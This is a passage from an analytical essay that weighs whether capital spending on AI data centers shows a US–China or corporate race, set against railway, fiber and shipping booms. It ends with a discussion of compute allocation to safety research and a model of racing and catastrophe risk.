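| Two large companies, third quarter | Tencent $12.2 billion, Alibaba $7.5 billion | Amazon $75.9 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion |
| Data-center capacity at year-end | Over 24 GW | 56 GW |

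The third-quarter figures for Tencent and Alibaba come from Ganglani's *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (2026). ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is privately held, so outsiders have to rely on leaks. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) relayed a report that ByteDance would spend 160 billion yuan in 2026. Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026) implies spending of at least 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion. Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported that the company was considering more than twice that.

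China does not seem to be closing the gap quickly. According to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, Rhodium Group has also estimated that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centers as Chinese ones in 2025. This estimate and the ratio of six for 2026 probably count different things, so the difference between them is not good evidence of rapid progress. If Chinese spending is doubling to $139 billion, it was about $68 billion in 2025, and ten times that is $680 billion, far more than the $410 billion that the four largest American spenders invested that year.

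Relative to revenue, Chinese companies' capital spending is almost as heavy as that of American ones. In the third quarter, capital spending was 39% of revenue at Tencent, the same share as at Microsoft in 2025, and 19% at Alibaba. According to 金融界, the investment bank Jefferies calculated that Chinese cloud companies spent 25% of their sales on capital assets in the second quarter, compared with 33% for American ones.

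The gap is also smaller when measured in gigawatts. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, tracked more than 1,000 facilities and found that China has over two-fifths of the American capacity. But that capacity includes older data centers that run ordinary software, and many Chinese buildings are partly empty. Chips account for most of the cost of an AI data center, and they are where China is furthest behind.

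State support is harder to measure in the same unit. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that government guidance funds, which channel state money into favored industries, have gathered commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion). That total covers two decades and includes electric cars, renewable energy and telecom networks, so it is a poor measure of AI spending in 2026.

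State-owned telecom carriers own about a third of China's data-center capacity, and some of their spending is already counted in the $139 billion. The state-owned grid companies plan to invest 5 trillion yuan from 2026 to 2030, according to Everlyn and colleagues. That is about $149 billion a year, more than the country spends on AI infrastructure, though the grid serves every industry.

Rhodium Group expects China's state-led investment to remain focused on chips rather than the leading AI developers. This looks more like a policy of self-sufficiency than an attempt to reach advanced AI first. However, Chinese developers lack chips more than anything else, so a government that wanted to be first might also focus on chips.

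### Why low spending can hide high ambition

Suppose one Chinese company wants to buy $50 billion of AI chips and another wants $15 billion, but export controls limit each to $15 billion. Both spend $15 billion, and their accounts look the same. When supply is limited, spending is only a lower bound on how much a company wanted to buy.

Tencent's case shows that low capital spending can reflect a shortage of chips rather than a lack of interest in AI. Its spending fell during 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, and in the third quarter it spent only about 13 billion yuan. A year later, after Chinese chip production had grown and Nvidia's H200 chips had become easier to get, it spent 81.4 billion yuan. Some of the increase reflects higher equipment prices, and Tencent's ambitions may also have grown.

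Renting also hides some of China's demand for computing. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese companies rent hundreds of thousands of AI chips from Western cloud providers. They expect Chinese companies' leases of overseas data centers to approach 4 gigawatts by 2029, twice the 2026 level. When a Chinese developer rents chips from an American cloud company, the cloud company's purchase of those chips counts as American capital spending, so part of the gap between the two countries' totals reflects who owns the chips rather than who uses them.

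In November 2026 the US government moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a license if they are for data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule, which took effect on November 19, also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

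Chinese companies changed their plans almost at once. In September, Alibaba had set a target of 20 gigawatts of data centers worldwide by 2032, according to China Daily's *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032* (2026). TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调* reported that two months later its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said new policies on computing might lead Alibaba to lower the target and its capital spending. He also said the company would invest more actively in Chinese chips. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Its president, Martin Lau, said the next version of its main AI model would take longer to train. "It sets everyone back in China," he told analysts. If Alibaba's spending falls in 2028, that will be no better evidence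 of restraint than Microsoft's 2026 budget cuts were.

Export controls can also push spending up. If a domestic chip provides half as much computing power per dollar as the Nvidia chip it replaces, a company has to spend twice as much to get the same amount. A growing Chinese budget could therefore mean that China is falling behind.

Logan Wright, a co-author of Rhodium Group's study, thinks money may limit China more than chips in the long run (*China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn*, 2026). The revenue of the companies' AI labs covers less than 8% of this year's spending. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow of minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, compared with plus 170 billion in 2025. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes the founder of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the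 largest models." However, Tencent's sudden sixfold increase in spending when chip supply improved suggests that chips were the tighter limit in 2025, since a company short of money could not have afforded it.

In 2025, Chinese regulators told companies not to buy some Nvidia chips that Washington would have let them buy, and Feng reports that ByteDance is spending more of its budget on domestic chips partly because the government wants it to. If Chinese chips are slower, as most developers seem to think, this policy delays the country's AI models in order to build a domestic chip industry. That is good evidence that China's government values independence highly, and some evidence that it is not putting the race to advanced AI above everything else. It might also believe that its companies can only win a long race with chips that no foreign government can cut off.

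### Do American companies follow Chinese spending?

American AI companies often mention China when they ask their government for help. In October 2025, OpenAI told the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51, and asked for help building much more. Executives at Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, however, explain their budgets to investors mostly in terms of customers, shortages and the technical frontier. A company that set its budget by Chinese spending would have good reason to tell investors so, since they are paying for it.

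Export controls nearly create the conditions required for the RESPONSE test, because they restrict Chinese companies and leave American ones free to build. In 2025, when Tencent was short of chips, the four largest American spenders raised their capital spending by two-thirds. Tencent's shortage would have given them a reason to slow down if they had been trying to match it.

The test is weak, though, because other Chinese companies spent more that year. ByteDance's budget was about 80 billion yuan in 2024, according to Silicon UK's *ByteDance Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom*, and grew to about 150 billion in 2025. Export controls also send more business to American companies, which could lead them to build more even without a race.

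Chinese spending may also be too small to have a visible effect on American spending. Suppose a Chinese firm joins the four-firm raffle described earlier but can get only $30 billion of chips. Each of the four would then spend about $182 billion instead of $187.5 billion, a decrease of about 3%, because the newcomer takes some of the prize. American companies could therefore be racing one another intensely while barely reacting to China's budgets.

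American developers may react more to Chinese models than to Chinese spending. A cheap model that anyone can download threatens their prices, whatever it cost to train. But the best reply might be a better or cheaper model, which does not obviously require a larger data center.

The influence more plausibly runs in the other direction. Bloomberg reported that ByteDance wanted its larger budget so it could lead the Chinese market and challenge the top American companies abroad. Chinese companies also see an ordinary business opportunity. According to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026), Wu expects Alibaba's investments in AI computing to pay for themselves within three years. The adjusted operating profit of Alibaba's cloud business more than doubled over the year to September.

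### Seven government-backed programs

Governments often announce totals that combine public money with investment promised by companies. The table gives committed money where a figure exists. The European entry is current as of June 2026, and the others are based on official and company announcements made between March 2024 and January 2026.

| Program | Money committed | Chips or power | Who pays | Stated purpose |
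|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI gigafactories | €20 billion planned, none awarded | Four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Mostly private consortia, partly the EU and member states | Train very large models in Europe |
| Stargate UAE | No public total | 1 GW planned, the first 200 MW due in 2026 | G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company | Serve the region as an AI hub |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Up to $1.2 billion of financing for a first 250 MW | About 1.9 GW planned by 2030 | The state's Public Investment Fund, lenders and partners | Diversify the economy and sell computing |
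| IndiaAI Mission | 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) over five years | About 38,000 chips | Government subsidizes the use of privately owned chips | Cheap computing for startups and researchers, and Indian models |
| British compute program | Up to £2 billion through 2030 | Twentyfold growth in public AI research computing | Government | Computing for researchers and national capability |
| South Korean program | 1.46 trillion won ($1 billion) in 2025 | 13,000 chips bought, 260,000 planned | Government for the first, companies for about four-fifths of the second | Become one of the top three AI powers |
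| US Genesis Mission | $320 million in first awards | Energy Department supercomputers, including one planned with 100,000 chips | Energy Department and partner companies | Double the productivity of American research in a decade |

The sums are small compared with company budgets. At their third-quarter rate, the four largest American companies spend the equivalent of the EU's €20 billion in about ten days.

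Europe is also slow. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, point out that the European Commission received 76 nonbinding expressions of interest in gigafactories in June 2025, the month the Stargate site in Texas got its first chips. By December, that site was running an estimated 100,000 chips, about as many as the EU wants in one gigafactory. The Commission had still not issued its formal call for proposals by June 2026. A government would surely have moved faster if it believed that the first country to reach advanced AI would dominate the others, but the EU's members also have to agree on where the sites go and who pays for them.

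The gigafactories, the British program and the Indian subsidies are all meant to give domestic researchers and companies computing power at home. They reduce dependence on American cloud companies but do little to reduce dependence on American chips, because all three rely heavily on Nvidia's. India's program spreads its chips over many users, which makes sense as industrial policy but would be an odd way to try to train the world's best model.

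The Gulf projects look mostly like industrial policy. Both countries have energy and capital, and hope to sell computing to foreign customers. OpenAI will help operate the Abu Dhabi site and will be its main user, so the site would add less to the Emirates' independence than its size suggests.

Both projects also need American export licenses. In November 2025 the US government approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each to G42 and Humain. The Texas site used about 2 kilowatts per chip, so 35,000 chips would need roughly 70 megawatts, or 7% of the planned gigawatt. The Carnegie researchers add that Iran's military has publicly threatened Stargate UAE, and that war insurance in the Gulf became many times more expensive in 2026.

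South Korea's stated aim is to rank in the top three, so if the other leading countries doubled their capacity, it would have to expand too. The definition of racing requires this kind of response. Humain's chief executive has said he wants Humain to be the third-largest provider of AI computing, after the United States and China. Neither aims to be first. These targets may also be partly promotional, since governments and companies often advertise programs by rank, and buying 13,000 chips would be a modest start for South Korea if it took its target literally.

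The Genesis Mission uses stronger language than the other national programs but has the least new money. President Trump's order of November 2025 says America is in a race for technological dominance in AI, and compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year, equivalent to roughly $125 billion a year today. The Genesis Mission's first awards totaled $320 million. The mission also relies on supercomputers that the Energy Department was already planning, and mainly supports science, so it may be best understood as a research program described as part of a race.

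Even a country's total data-center spending is a poor sign that it is racing. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that spending on data centers and plants that make computing equipment has reached 0.8% of GDP in the United States and more than 1% in Australia. Hardly anyone thinks Australia is in an AI race, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no large AI cluster operating there.

### Who owns the big clusters

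*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, is the best-known count of large AI clusters. In its data on 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, companies' share of computing power rose from about 40% to 80%, while the share owned by governments and universities fell below 20%. About 75% of the computing power was in the United States and 15% in China. The data covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world total, so secret government clusters or unreported Chinese ones could change these shares.

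I don't expect a newer count to reverse it, because company spending has roughly doubled again since then. Phillips-Robins and colleagues still put the American share at about 75% for 2025 and the EU's below 5%. They also estimate that Google alone holds around a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

Public computing power can grow even as its share of the total falls. If total computing power grows tenfold while the public share falls from 60% to 20%, public computing power more than triples.

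Public and private spending are also hard to separate outside the United States. China's telecom carriers are state-controlled companies, and Humain is a company owned by a state fund. Stargate UAE involves several American firms and a company with close ties to Abu Dhabi's rulers. Governments have a larger role in these efforts than the label "private" would suggest, but calling them all public would imply that ministries decide how many chips the companies buy.

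### Is this too little money for an arms race?

Companies buy most of the computing equipment for AI, mainly to earn money, whereas governments in an arms race buy weapons because their rivals do. If the American government believed that national survival depended on reaching advanced AI first, one might expect it to spend something like the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the related argument that the evidence of a Chinese sprint toward superintelligence is thin and that talk of a race could help create one.

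A government doesn't have to buy what companies are already building. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the largest American technology companies will spend about 2% of the country's GDP on computing clusters in 2026, five times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Another $100 billion of public money might mostly drive up the price of chips. The government can do more by issuing permits quickly, providing land and power, and denying chips to rivals.

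The Carnegie study indicates the value of faster permitting. In its model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million, compared with $441 million for a doubling of electricity prices and $338 million for the loss of typical state tax breaks. For a 1-gigawatt campus, saving a year would be worth roughly $5.5 billion if the benefit rises in proportion to size. That is more than the British, Indian and South Korean governments' commitments in the table combined. Faster permitting might cost the government little money, though it would bring political trouble.

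Permitting speed can also change a country's position. Data centers take about 24 months from approval to operation in the United States, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. If India alone cut its time by a year, it would rise from fifth to second among the ten countries in the model. If every country did so, the ranking would change much less, but all of them would get their data centers sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to pull ahead without speeding up the build-out as a whole. Their aim concerns relative position, even though it involves little public money.

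Faster permits for data centers don't by themselves show that a government is racing to build AI. They let a government compete without spending much, but governments also speed up permits for car factories and housing, and one that only wanted jobs would do the same for data centers.

Export controls are better evidence of rivalry because they impose a cost on the country that adopts them. In 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after Washington restricted a chip the company had designed for China. A government that cared only about its own industry would have let Nvidia sell the chips. Washington could still have had a motive other than being first, such as keeping the chips out of weapons programs. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the Commerce Department justifies the November rule on national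 security grounds and does not mention reaching any level of AI first.

American policy has not been consistent either. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Rhodium Group reports that shipments from August 2026 were expected to support Chinese spending in the second half of the year. In November, three months after those shipments began, Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to better chips abroad. The two decisions suggest that officials want to slow China down but will give up some of the American lead for money, or that they disagree about which matters more.

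## Railways, telecom fiber and ships

Earlier building booms can show whether overbuilding implies racing, because their results are known. British railways in the 1840s, American fiber-optic networks in the late 1990s and dry-bulk shipping over several cycles all produced more capacity than could earn a good return. The railway companies seem to have been racing, but the shipowners probably weren't, and the evidence for fiber is mixed, so overbuilding alone doesn't show a race.

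### British railways in the 1840s

Britain had about 2,400 miles of railway in 1845 and 6,600 in 1850. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) puts railway investment in the peak year, 1847, at £44 million, or 7.3% of GDP. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) uses an estimate of 6.7%. Both percentages are more than three times the roughly 2% of American GDP that the largest technology companies are expected to spend on computing clusters in 2026.

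Many railway investors hoped for dividends of 10% a year, when government bonds paid about 3%. Odlyzko calculates that to pay such dividends on the network that enthusiasts had in mind, the railways would have needed to increase their yearly revenue from £6 million in 1845 to about £60 million by the early 1850s. They built a smaller network, and their revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

Part of the error came from how promoters forecast traffic. They had to persuade Parliament that people needed a new line, so they hired "traffic takers", who counted the stagecoach passengers along the route and usually doubled the number. This had worked well for the lines of the 1830s. In the 1840s, however, several companies often planned lines through the same area, and each counted the same travelers. Members of Parliament frequently asked the traffic takers whether they had allowed for competing proposals,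 and the usual answer was no. The promoters of a line to Harrogate, for example, expected £20,000 a year, but the town ended up with three lines and theirs took in £10,557.

Anyone could have caught the mistake by adding up the forecasts. Stagecoaches in England and Wales had provided about 358 million passenger-miles of travel in 1834. Twice that, at the assumed fare of two pence a mile, comes to £6 million a year, and freight might have added £3 million. The forecasts for the lines Parliament approved, together with the revenue of existing lines, implied at least £24 million. (Actual revenue in 1851 was £14.4 million, because the economy grew and the traffic takers' method ignored growth.)

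Campbell and Turner measured how far the companies duplicated one another's routes. They removed each stretch of track from a digital map of the network and used a computer to search for another route. In 1843, 67% of the stretches had no alternative, but by 1850 only 18% of those same stretches had none. Some of the alternatives were longer, but companies with longer routes often cut their fares to compete.

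Campbell and Turner compare the established companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, since each had reason to build once its rivals did. By this account, the companies built because they were racing, not simply because their managers were incompetent.

In August 1846, George Carr Glyn, chairman of the London and North Western Railway, told shareholders that, in his personal opinion, the company could not keep up its dividend once it had finished its new works. The shares fell about 5% in two days. Glyn was overseeing an expansion that he expected to lower the return, as someone in a race might. The shareholders who sold had apparently not considered that the return would fall, so the managers may have been racing while the investors who funded the track overlooked the competition.

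Rivalry was only one reason for the poor returns. Districts that got their first station after 1843 had fewer people than those that already had one, so even a monopoly would have earned less on the later lines. At the York and North Midland Railway, lines that Parliament authorized before 1845 earned 7.65%, while those authorized in 1846 earned 0.07%.

Railway shares had fallen 66% from their peak by April 1850. Dividends at the established companies fell from 7.2% of the capital paid in to 2.9%, according to *Cross-Section of a ‘Bubble’* (Campbell, 2010). Passengers did much better than shareholders, as the number of stations quadrupled between 1843 and 1850 and the average fare fell from about 1.8 pence a mile in 1845 to 1.5 pence in 1848.

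Historians disagree about whether investors should have known better. Odlyzko thinks they could have known from simple arithmetic. Campbell finds that railway shares were priced like those of other companies with similar dividends, growth and risk. But he studies only railways that were already running in 1843, and his strongest result allows for dividend growth that investors could not yet have seen. Shares in the old lines could have been fairly priced while investing in the new ones was a mistake. Campbell and Turner found in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* that insiders put in a lot of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors, so fraud by insiders is a less likely explanation.

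The BIS lists canals, railways, electrification in the 1920s and the dotcom boom as cases where a real breakthrough attracted more capital than its returns could justify. People remember these booms because they failed. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes an earlier British railway boom, in the 1830s, that was wildly speculative but still made money for investors. Relative to GDP, it was about as large as a $2 trillion boom would have been in the United States in 2010.

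### American fiber in the late 1990s

Odlyzko estimates that the long-distance fiber networks telecom companies built across the United States cost on the order of $100 billion. That was about 1% of one year's GDP, and the spending was spread over several years. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, expects AI spending in 2026 to be a larger share of GDP than broadband construction was at its peak.

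Many fiber builders relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, the first rate multiplies traffic by about 2,000 and the second by eight. New equipment also let each strand of fiber carry far more data. Most of the new fiber was still unused when the industry crashed in 2001 and 2002. Several builders went bankrupt, including Williams Communications and Global Crossing, and internet users got cheap capacity for years afterward.

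Carriers' networks overlapped less than their maps suggested. If one company digs a route from New York to Chicago, another digs from Chicago to Denver, and they swap some fiber strands, both can advertise a network from New York to Denver. Adding up their maps then counts every mile twice. Hogendorn (2006), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, separated the miles that carriers owned from those they swapped or leased. He found signs of strategic overbuilding in the total mileage, but not in the miles carriers owned.

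Carriers may therefore have felt pressure to match their rivals' coverage and met much of it by trading, which cost far less than digging. That makes racing a weaker explanation for their construction spending. They could still have built too much capacity, because adding fiber strands costs little once a trench is dug.

### Shipowners who overlook one another

Dry-bulk ships carry cargo such as coal, grain and iron ore. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, Greenwood and Hanson (2015) found that when these ships' earnings were high, owners paid high prices for used ships and invested heavily in new ones, and later returns were low. The high earnings didn't last, largely because the new ships brought them down.

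Greenwood and Hanson attribute this to two errors by shipowners, who expect a rise in demand to last longer than it does and underestimate how many ships other owners will add in response.

A hypothetical example shows how the errors combine. Suppose a fleet has 100 ships, each earning $10 million a year, which just covers its cost. Every ten extra ships lower each ship's earnings by $1 million. A boom raises earnings to $14 million per ship, but only $2 million of the increase will last. The right response is to add 20 ships, which brings each ship's earnings back to $10 million once the boom fades.

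| Owners' mistake | Ships added | Later earnings per ship |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $10 million |
| They think the whole boom will last | 40 | $8 million |
| They notice only half of one another's orders | 40 | $8 million |
| Both | 80 | $4 million |

In the last case, owners keep ordering until they have noticed 40 new ships, and by then they have ordered 80. Greenwood and Hanson (2013), in the working-paper version of *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, report that they need both errors to explain the data.

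The shipowners in the example aren't racing, because they all hire out their ships at the market rate, and having more ships doesn't let an owner drive the others out or dominate the market. The owners would build less if they knew about every order.

The evidence for competition neglect is weaker in container shipping. *An analysis of irrational behaviour in container shipping*, a master's thesis, found that owners there also expected high earnings to last longer than they did. Heavy investment again tended to precede poor returns, but the relationship was not statistically significant, so the thesis rejected competition neglect. The sample may have been too small to establish the relationship. Container shipping also has fewer and larger companies, which may keep better track of one another.

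### Which pattern AI builders fit

Racing and competition neglect can both produce too much capacity, but they imply different reactions to rivals. Suppose a company learns that its rivals will build twice as much as it had thought. If it takes competition into account and isn't racing, it should cut its own plans, because the extra capacity will lower prices. If it neglects competition, it will barely change its plans. If it is racing to keep up, it will build more. As with the RESPONSE test, though, a company might also build more because it takes its rivals' plans as evidence of higher demand.

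Firms can know their rivals' plans and still show competition neglect, if they fail to work out what everyone's new capacity will do to prices. Shipowners can find out about one another's orders, and AI builders know about one another's spending because the largest publish their budgets.

Meta's spending fits a race better than it fits neglect of competition. Zuckerberg said a bust was quite possible and that he would still rather build too much than be late, whereas an owner who neglects competition doesn't see a glut coming. Amodei also considered what would happen if Anthropic bought too much computing capacity, and he compared its purchases with those of the biggest buyers.

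It is harder to tell whether the cloud companies are accounting for their rivals' new capacity. Their executives talk about customers waiting for capacity, but much less about prices once everyone's new data centers have opened. Jassy's forecast of fast growth at AWS, for example, doesn't show how much new capacity he expects from Microsoft and Google. He may have fully accounted for it and had no reason to discuss it with investors.

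OpenAI and Anthropic both need to earn hundreds of billions of dollars from customers by 2030 to pay for their computing, and many of those customers are the same businesses. If each developer expects to win most of the same budgets, the cloud companies' order backlogs depend on revenue that only one developer can collect, much as the three railway lines to Harrogate depended on the same passengers. Adding up the developers' forecasts, as one can for the railways, would help to check this, but the developers don't publish enough detail for outsiders to do so.

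A company could make both mistakes at once, building faster because of its rivals and underestimating how far their combined capacity will push down prices. For the AI developers and Meta, this seems at least as likely as either mistake alone. The evidence so far is also consistent with the cloud companies making neither mistake.

### Full data centers and empty cables

The most obvious difference from fiber is that AI capacity is scarce. The cloud companies report a shortage, and Anthropic has paid extra for short-term computing. Anthropic's payments are better evidence than the reports, because the cloud companies benefit from saying they are sold out.

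Customers may not use all the capacity they have bought, and the cloud companies don't report how much their chips are used. Many data centers in China are partly empty. But buyers with a lot of idle capacity would have little reason to pay a premium for more.

A shortage now is weak evidence against a glut later. In shipping, high earnings came just before poor returns. Railway dividends peaked in July 1847, and construction spending peaked the same year. Full data centers in 2026 suggest that the companies didn't overbuild in 2024, but the capacity they are ordering for 2028 will compete with everything else that opens by then. The BIS warns that the long contracts firms sign during a shortage may add to overbuilding.

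AI chips also have a shorter useful life than rails, which leaves less time for demand to catch up. British railway revenue more than doubled between 1850 and 1860, to £26.4 million, and the track was still usable when the traffic came. A chip bought in 2026 will be obsolete long before 2036. But a glut of chips would shrink faster than a glut of rails or ships, because owners could stop replacing old chips.

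The AI boom also has far fewer builders than the railway boom did. Promoters proposed an estimated 1,263 new railways in the autumn of 1845 alone, while four companies account for most of the spending on AI data centers. Each is large enough to notice how its own building affects prices, which should make competition neglect less likely. But each has only three main rivals to watch, which makes it easier to race. The four companies are rich enough to survive losses that ruined many railway investors, so they can keep overspending for longer.

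Railway construction continued long after investors had lost their enthusiasm. Share prices peaked in 1845, but spending peaked in 1847 and was still £13 million in 1850, as much as in 1845. Companies had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it. AI companies also have commitments that run for years, so high spending in 2027 or 2028 may partly reflect what they believed in 2026.

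## What a spending race says about safety

People worry about an AI race mainly because developers in a race may move too fast or take too little care. Spending is only indirect evidence of either. The money buys computing power, which each developer divides among serving customers, building more capable models, and safety research meant to keep models from causing harm. The developer then decides when a model is safe enough to release. Only the division of computing power and the release decisions bear directly on caution.

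Two developers with identical capital spending can divide their computing differently between stronger models and safety. If each has $10 billion of computing, one might put 70% of it into stronger models and 2% into safety, while the other puts 20% into each.

Much of the money doesn't reach the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

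### Does more spending mean faster progress?

Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying the company's internal data. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. During METR's study, Amodei called on the industry to slow down.

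METR thinks much of the acceleration came from AI assistance. That assistance also uses computing power, so it isn't fully separate from the spending. But Anthropic would probably have sped up somewhat even with a flat budget, because its models had become better research assistants. METR's estimate is hard to check. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

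### How developers divide their computing power

Figures for the division exist for only a few companies and periods. The OpenAI figures come from Epoch AI. The 2025 figures for Anthropic come from Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, which puts research computing at $4.1 billion and serving customers at $2.7 billion. The last row uses the Anthropic spending figures given earlier.

| | Serving customers | Research and development |
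|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Less than half | More than half |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 40% | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | About 27% | About 73%, including other internal uses |

Both companies' computing grew several-fold over these periods, yet OpenAI's research share fell and Anthropic's seems to have risen. The two Anthropic rows come from different sources, so part of the rise may be due to differences in accounting. An outsider therefore can't tell from a growing budget whether the research share is rising or falling.

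The share of computing that goes to research can also mislead on its own. OpenAI's computing power more than quadrupled in 2025, so even if its research share had fallen from 70% to 50%, it would have had about three times as much computing for research as the year before.

Research and development includes safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's own estimate that safety took 6% of its research computing in a single week, July 13 to 20. If research took 60% to 73% of all Anthropic's computing, safety took about 4% of the total. This share is a poor measure of how careful the company is, since a researcher can find a dangerous flaw with very few chips. But it shows that Anthropic could double its safety computing without noticeably changing its budget.

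Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe a system in which each company would log every job on its chips, with the hours used and the purpose, and disclose the totals. In their hypothetical example, a company puts 66% of its computing into capability research if it isn't slowing down and 20% if it is. They don't think logs alone could verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel their work, but they argue that tougher audits could keep the error to about 6%.

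### A race with no trace in capital spending

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race around this division. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers three developers in what he calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer's computing power doubles every six months regardless of its choices. Each developer puts 5% of that power into safety, chooses a share $x$ for capability research and uses the rest to serve customers.

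Progress rises with the square root of research computing, so a developer needs four times as much to go twice as fast. With Gan's numbers, the takeoff period lasts $T$ months, where

$$2^{T/12} = 1 + 1.83\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{x}}.$$

A developer that puts half its computing into research finishes in 18 months, and one that puts in a quarter takes 22 months. The difference is small because the slower developer does more of its research later, when it has more chips.

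In the model, going slower reduces danger because safety knowledge builds up over time. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. A catastrophe at one developer ruins all three, but each developer counts only its own third of the danger it creates. As in the earlier contests, arriving sooner also improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. A developer one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level.

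| | Computing used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule is the single research share that would be best for the three developers jointly. If all three slow down together, none falls behind the others, and the only remaining drawback is that they collect their profits later.

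In each of the first 18 months, the racing developers and the slower ones under the common rule own exactly the same amount of computing power, so an outsider tracking their capital spending could not tell them apart. By the end of the takeoff period, the slower developers would have installed far more, about 2,900 times their starting capacity compared with eight times for the racers. Racing in this model depends entirely on how developers use their computing power, so capital spending can't measure it.

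Gan assumed this result by fixing the growth of computing power in advance. Real developers choose how much computing power to buy, and nobody could finance almost six years of doubling every six months. If developers that wanted to go slowly also bought fewer chips, spending would be some evidence about the race. A more defensible conclusion is that a budget limits how fast a developer can go but doesn't show how fast it chooses to go. For example, a developer whose computing power quadruples can keep its research computing constant by cutting the share used for research to a quarter of what it was.

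### How much of the speed comes from the contest?

If the prize no longer depended on speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. That is 63 of the 69 percentage points that the common rule would remove, or 91%. But this share depends on which of the two causes of racing is removed first. If each developer first had to take into account all the danger it created, the probability would fall to 33%. Making the prize independent of speed would then account for only 27 of the 69 points, or 39%. The average of the two shares is 65%.

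The order matters because the causes multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger it creates gives everything it gains from speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to that danger.

The contest also matters less if AI is less dangerous. When Gan lowers the racing developers' probability of catastrophe to 25%, the two estimates fall to 69% and 20%, and the average to 44%. If the probability is below about 12%, the developers would put more than half their computing into research even with no prize for speed, since they would have little to lose. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%, although the researchers weren't asked about a fast takeoff in particular.

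Gan says the numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed the 50% research share and then chose the strength of the contest that would produce it. He therefore calculated how much a head start would have to be worth for three developers to race through the takeoff period in 18 months, but didn't show that they would. If the contest were half as strong, they would put 8% of their computing into research and take 29 months; if it were twice as strong, they would put in 95% and take 15 months.

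The 69-month figure deserves even less weight as a forecast. The developers in the model place no value on the revenue they earn along the way or on the benefits of better AI to everyone else, so they lose almost nothing by delaying.

### Do debts push developers to release early?

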